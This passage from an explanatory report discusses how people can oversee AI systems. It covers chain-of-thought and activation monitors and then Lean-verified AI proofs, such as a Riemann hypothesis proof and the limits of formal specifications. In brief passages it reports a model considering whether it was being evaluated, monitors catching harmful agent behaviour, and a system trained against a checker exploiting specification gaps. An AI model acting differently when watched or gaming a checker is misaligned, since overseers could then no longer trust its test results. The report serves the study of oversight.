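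The benchmarks used to estimate Astra's time horizon include a similar test in which the model acts as the monitor. It must find harmful behaviour in 263 records of AI agents at work, with a false alarm rate of at most 1.5%. Astra caught 54% of the cases from the agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. The reasoning in those records was clearly revealing, so the gain would be smaller for agents that write down less of their reasoning.

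Reading the text can also show when a safety test is a poor guide to real use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks the situation is real.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes, as well as bad intent, among the things a monitor should detect. A model that misreads a chest scan has no harmful plan to write down, and its reasoning may be honest and sensible but still omit the cue that misled it. Monitors' success at catching sabotage is therefore weak evidence that they could catch a wrong answer produced by a non-human strategy.

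### Monitors that read internal activity

Researchers could also look for warning signs in the network's activations. Pachocki hopes to combine this with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors that have direct access to a model's internals.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect when a model had relied on a hint placed in the question. It covered models that reason in words and models that reason in vectors. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, gave the most consistent results when it read the activations at the answer. Those activations contained signs of the hint even when the model had written no readable reasoning.

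This is encouraging for latent reasoning, but the researchers had planted the hints, so they could give the probe labeled examples to learn from. The supervisor of the guarded diamond had no such examples for the cases that mattered most, and nobody can label examples of a concept that people don't have. A probe might detect that a model is relying on unusual activity, but a person would still have to find out whether that activity leads to good answers.

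For now, these tools don't replace readable text. Taylor and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses. In September, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

### Keeping the text readable

Developers can also try to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that they measure monitorability during training, go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops, and consider the effect on monitorability before adopting a new architecture.

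Training may make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to keep as much information as possible about their final output in their chain of thought. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade a particular monitor. It substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and also made ordinary models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. However, text that lets a reader predict an answer doesn't necessarily explain how the model reached it or show whether it is right.

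OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. The developer has to run more computation each time someone uses the model.

Such trade-offs are easier to accept if competitors accept them too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish standard evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much reading the text helps. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one.

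Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that training a model's written reasoning directly could make the model safer. If so, a strict rule against such training would give up some of that benefit. The rule can also preserve only reasoning that a model would write down anyway. A smaller model that needs a long deduction will leave a longer record, but if a task depends on thousands of weak cues, more writing may add nothing that a person could check.

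## Systems in use: machine-checked proofs that people cannot yet follow

A chain of thought helps a monitor only if the monitor can understand it. In mathematics, people now accept some AI-written proofs that nobody has read in full or could explain, because computers have checked every step.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook proof would write the numbers as 2a and 2b and point out that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A Lean proof has to supply a + b as the number whose double is the sum, and cite the rule for taking out the factor of 2. If the proof cites a rule that doesn't apply, Lean rejects it.

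Mathematicians rarely write all these steps themselves. They use programs that search for steps, or have an AI model write the whole proof. Nobody has to trust these programs or the model, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof by applying a fixed set of logical rules. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes the kernel as relatively simple and readable by people.

Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true therefore needs to read only the statement, the definitions of its terms, and the list of assumptions, which Lean prints on request. Most mathematics needs no more than three standard assumptions. If the author told Lean to accept a step without proof, the list shows an extra assumption. As with the chess tablebases, people can trust the result because they understand the procedure behind it.

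### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates such counts. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate for a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million. The exact hypothesis is that the zeta function ζ(s), whose inputs are complex numbers, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½.

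On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He thought the written version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, was too poor to publish, so he released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Cutts calculates that one person would need more than 13 years of working days just to read the code.

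The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days earlier (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

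1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a lookalike? An author could hide an altered definition of ζ somewhere in the files that makes the theorem trivial. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly Mathlib's.
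4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of them worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on university computers. The proof used only the three standard assumptions, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels in five hours. Reading those lines at Cutts's pace would take about 16 working days, and someone could read them all without understanding them.

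### The lines that people have to read

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines of the statement clause by clause, because no machine can check that they mean what mathematicians mean.

The line about ζ is the safest, since it was written well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that produced both this statement and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have made it hard to prove known results.

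Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a family of related functions. It had to supply its own statements for these, and they cover only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. The word "strictly" matters. One function in the family adds up only the odd terms of the zeta function:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s).

The factor in brackets is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it, all with real part 0. The statement would have been false if it had included these points.

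That mistake would have been discovered, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the lines had covered zeros with a real part strictly between 1 and 2, where these functions have none, Lean would have accepted a short, correct proof of a long-known result. Every compiler and kernel check would have passed, and only a person reading the statement would have noticed the error.

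### What people understand so far

Buzzard said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports. The outline is clearer than that remark suggests. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into three parts:

1. Certain sums over the primes up to x stay below a limit of roughly √x throughout some very long stretches.
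2. If ζ had a zero with a real part above ½, the sums would have to break that limit.
3. A known symmetry pairs every zero to the right of ½ with one to the left, so there are none on the left either, apart from −2, −4 and so on.

Mathematicians understand the methods in the last two parts well. The first part is the difficult one, because it uses chains of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. If x were a trillion, a chain would have about a million lifts.

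Several people are trying to explain that part. The day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a guide written with three AI models, and its second version has 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. McBurnett lists two later accounts, a 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page version that identifies the steps taken on trust. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, assuming three published theorems hold, even though no one could yet fully explain the method.

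The tools in Naskręcki's outline all come from human mathematics, so the proof is closer to an unfamiliar combination of known tools than to reasoning with concepts that people lack. But Lean's kernel would have checked the proof in the same way if Claude had invented every concept in it and defined each one in Lean.

### A human proof that failed

Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proof on the same day as Alpöge. Alessandro Masullo of Stanford had written the 940-page proof without AI. According to *Riemann und die Maschine* (Aigner, 2026), Masullo had reportedly worked on it for twelve years, and Vakil said the checking had been going well. Another mathematician had been reading it for months.

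About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems. Some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he wanted to prove.

Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned, and many of the 293 errors may be minor and easy to fix. Still, experts spent months on an argument that a person wrote for other people, and they did not report the step that invalidates it. An argument that uses familiar concepts can be harder to judge than one that uses alien concepts, if only the second is written in a form that a machine can check.

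### A refutation that people could simplify

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method's worst-case time grows at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so that adding some fixed number of variables would always double it.

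In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The speed of the rewriting can't fully explain the difference between the two cases, since the Riemann proof also became more than 200 times shorter within days. The type of claim probably matters. One sufficiently fast algorithm is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a researcher who sees why it works can replace parts of it with simpler ones, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. The Riemann proof also requires far more background. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge himself has said he hasn't mastered some of the areas it uses.

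These explanations are guesses based on two examples. In both, though, the Lean proof settled whether the result was true, so no one had to wait for a simpler proof to find out.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute fifty years ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five.

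In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem from beginning to end. People believed the theorem partly because a machine had produced a certain result, which is more like relying on an experiment than following a proof. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem also accepts a change in what "proof" means.

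Part of the worry was that the program might contain a mistake. Georges Gonthier dealt with that in 2005 by formalising the whole proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. But the cases were still just as hard for people to survey. Even so, people understood much more of the 1976 proof than they do of the Riemann proof. They knew why checking the list was enough and could have checked any one arrangement themselves.

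### What a correct proof may leave out

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) lists five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. When proofs were scarce, progress on one goal of mathematics usually brought progress on the others. AI systems can now produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, so a new proof is no longer a reliable sign of progress on the other goals. Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level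 talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

Tao also warns against AI-written text that is too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. If every step looks equally easy, a reviewer with limited time has fewer clues about where errors might be.

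In a post that September, Tao (2026) gave the example of an open problem about the equations for fluid flow. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the problem's main value lies in the new ideas that a solution might bring. He feared that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of such ideas. According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), OpenAI announced a solution five days later.

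Some mathematicians think understanding is necessary even for people who only want answers. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that without it people often ask the wrong question, so a correct answer doesn't give them what they need. He mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little influence because other mathematicians can't follow it.

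De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think the value of a proof lies in the kind of reason it gives. A person can in principle go through a proof without taking anybody's word for it, but has to trust the checkers when the proof is 17 million lines long. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on each other outside their own fields, and that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

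The opposing view is that mathematicians asked whether the hypothesis is true and now know that it is. Cutts argues that anyone who accepts Lean as reliable has to accept the Riemann proof as a proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of earlier theorems assumed the hypothesis. Those theorems now hold even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true.

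Much of the disagreement is about what people want from mathematics. A supervisor who only has to accept or reject a theorem doesn't need the insight, or even the system's track record, because each new proof is checked separately. Cohn's argument is a bigger problem for supervisors, because somebody still has to know which statement to ask for.

### Software with a formal specification

Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software meets a specification, which is an exact description of what it must do. One example on Lean's website is Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then give the model and the production code the same inputs and compare the results.

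The proofs cover every possible input, but they apply only to the model. Engineers compare the model with the real code only on the inputs they try, so an error can survive where the two differ on an input nobody tested.

An error can also be in the specification. Suppose an AI system has to write a seat-booking program, and the specification requires only that the program never sell one seat to two people. A program that never sells anything meets this requirement. The customer could add that a request for an available seat must succeed, but the program could still let one person reserve the whole theatre without paying. Training a system to pass the checker rewards it for finding such gaps.

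Other errors come from the software around the verified part. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Most occurred where the verified code relied on false assumptions about unverified code, and none were in the verified protocols.

The written explanation published with a verified result may also be wrong. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's fluid-flow result doesn't correspond to the written proof. In that case, a successful check of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is valid, and anyone who reads the written proof to learn how the Lean proof works would be studying a different argument.

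| Claim | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | The whole claim | Whether the statement and its definitions are right |
| A booking program works properly | A model of it never sells a seat twice | Whether requirements are missing, and whether the real program matches the model |
| A network reads chest scans reliably | For some networks, that tiny changes to a scan don't alter the verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
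| A plan is safe | Limits on quantities in a model of the plan | Whether the limits and the model cover the real dangers |

### When the claim has no exact statement

If a claim has an exact statement and a complete formal proof, it no longer matters how strange the reasoning behind it is. "This plan is safe" has no exact statement. An engineer could define a safe plan for a reactor as one in which the core never gets hotter than some limit, and prove that a given plan meets the definition. But the proof would be about equations that describe the reactor, so it wouldn't cover a stuck valve that the equations leave out. The definition also wouldn't rule out a leak while the core is cool.

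The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also unusually easy to trust. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for generations, and experts had checked the Lean version before any proof depended on it. A definition of safety for a new AI model would have no such history. The model's developers might write the definition under time pressure, with help from the kind of system it is meant to constrain.

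Developers can still prove narrower claims. For example, they could prove that the software around an AI agent lets it connect only to a fixed list of websites, however the agent reasons. That would rule out some kinds of harm, but it wouldn't cover how people act on what the agent writes, so the agent could still cause harm by posting bad advice on a permitted site.
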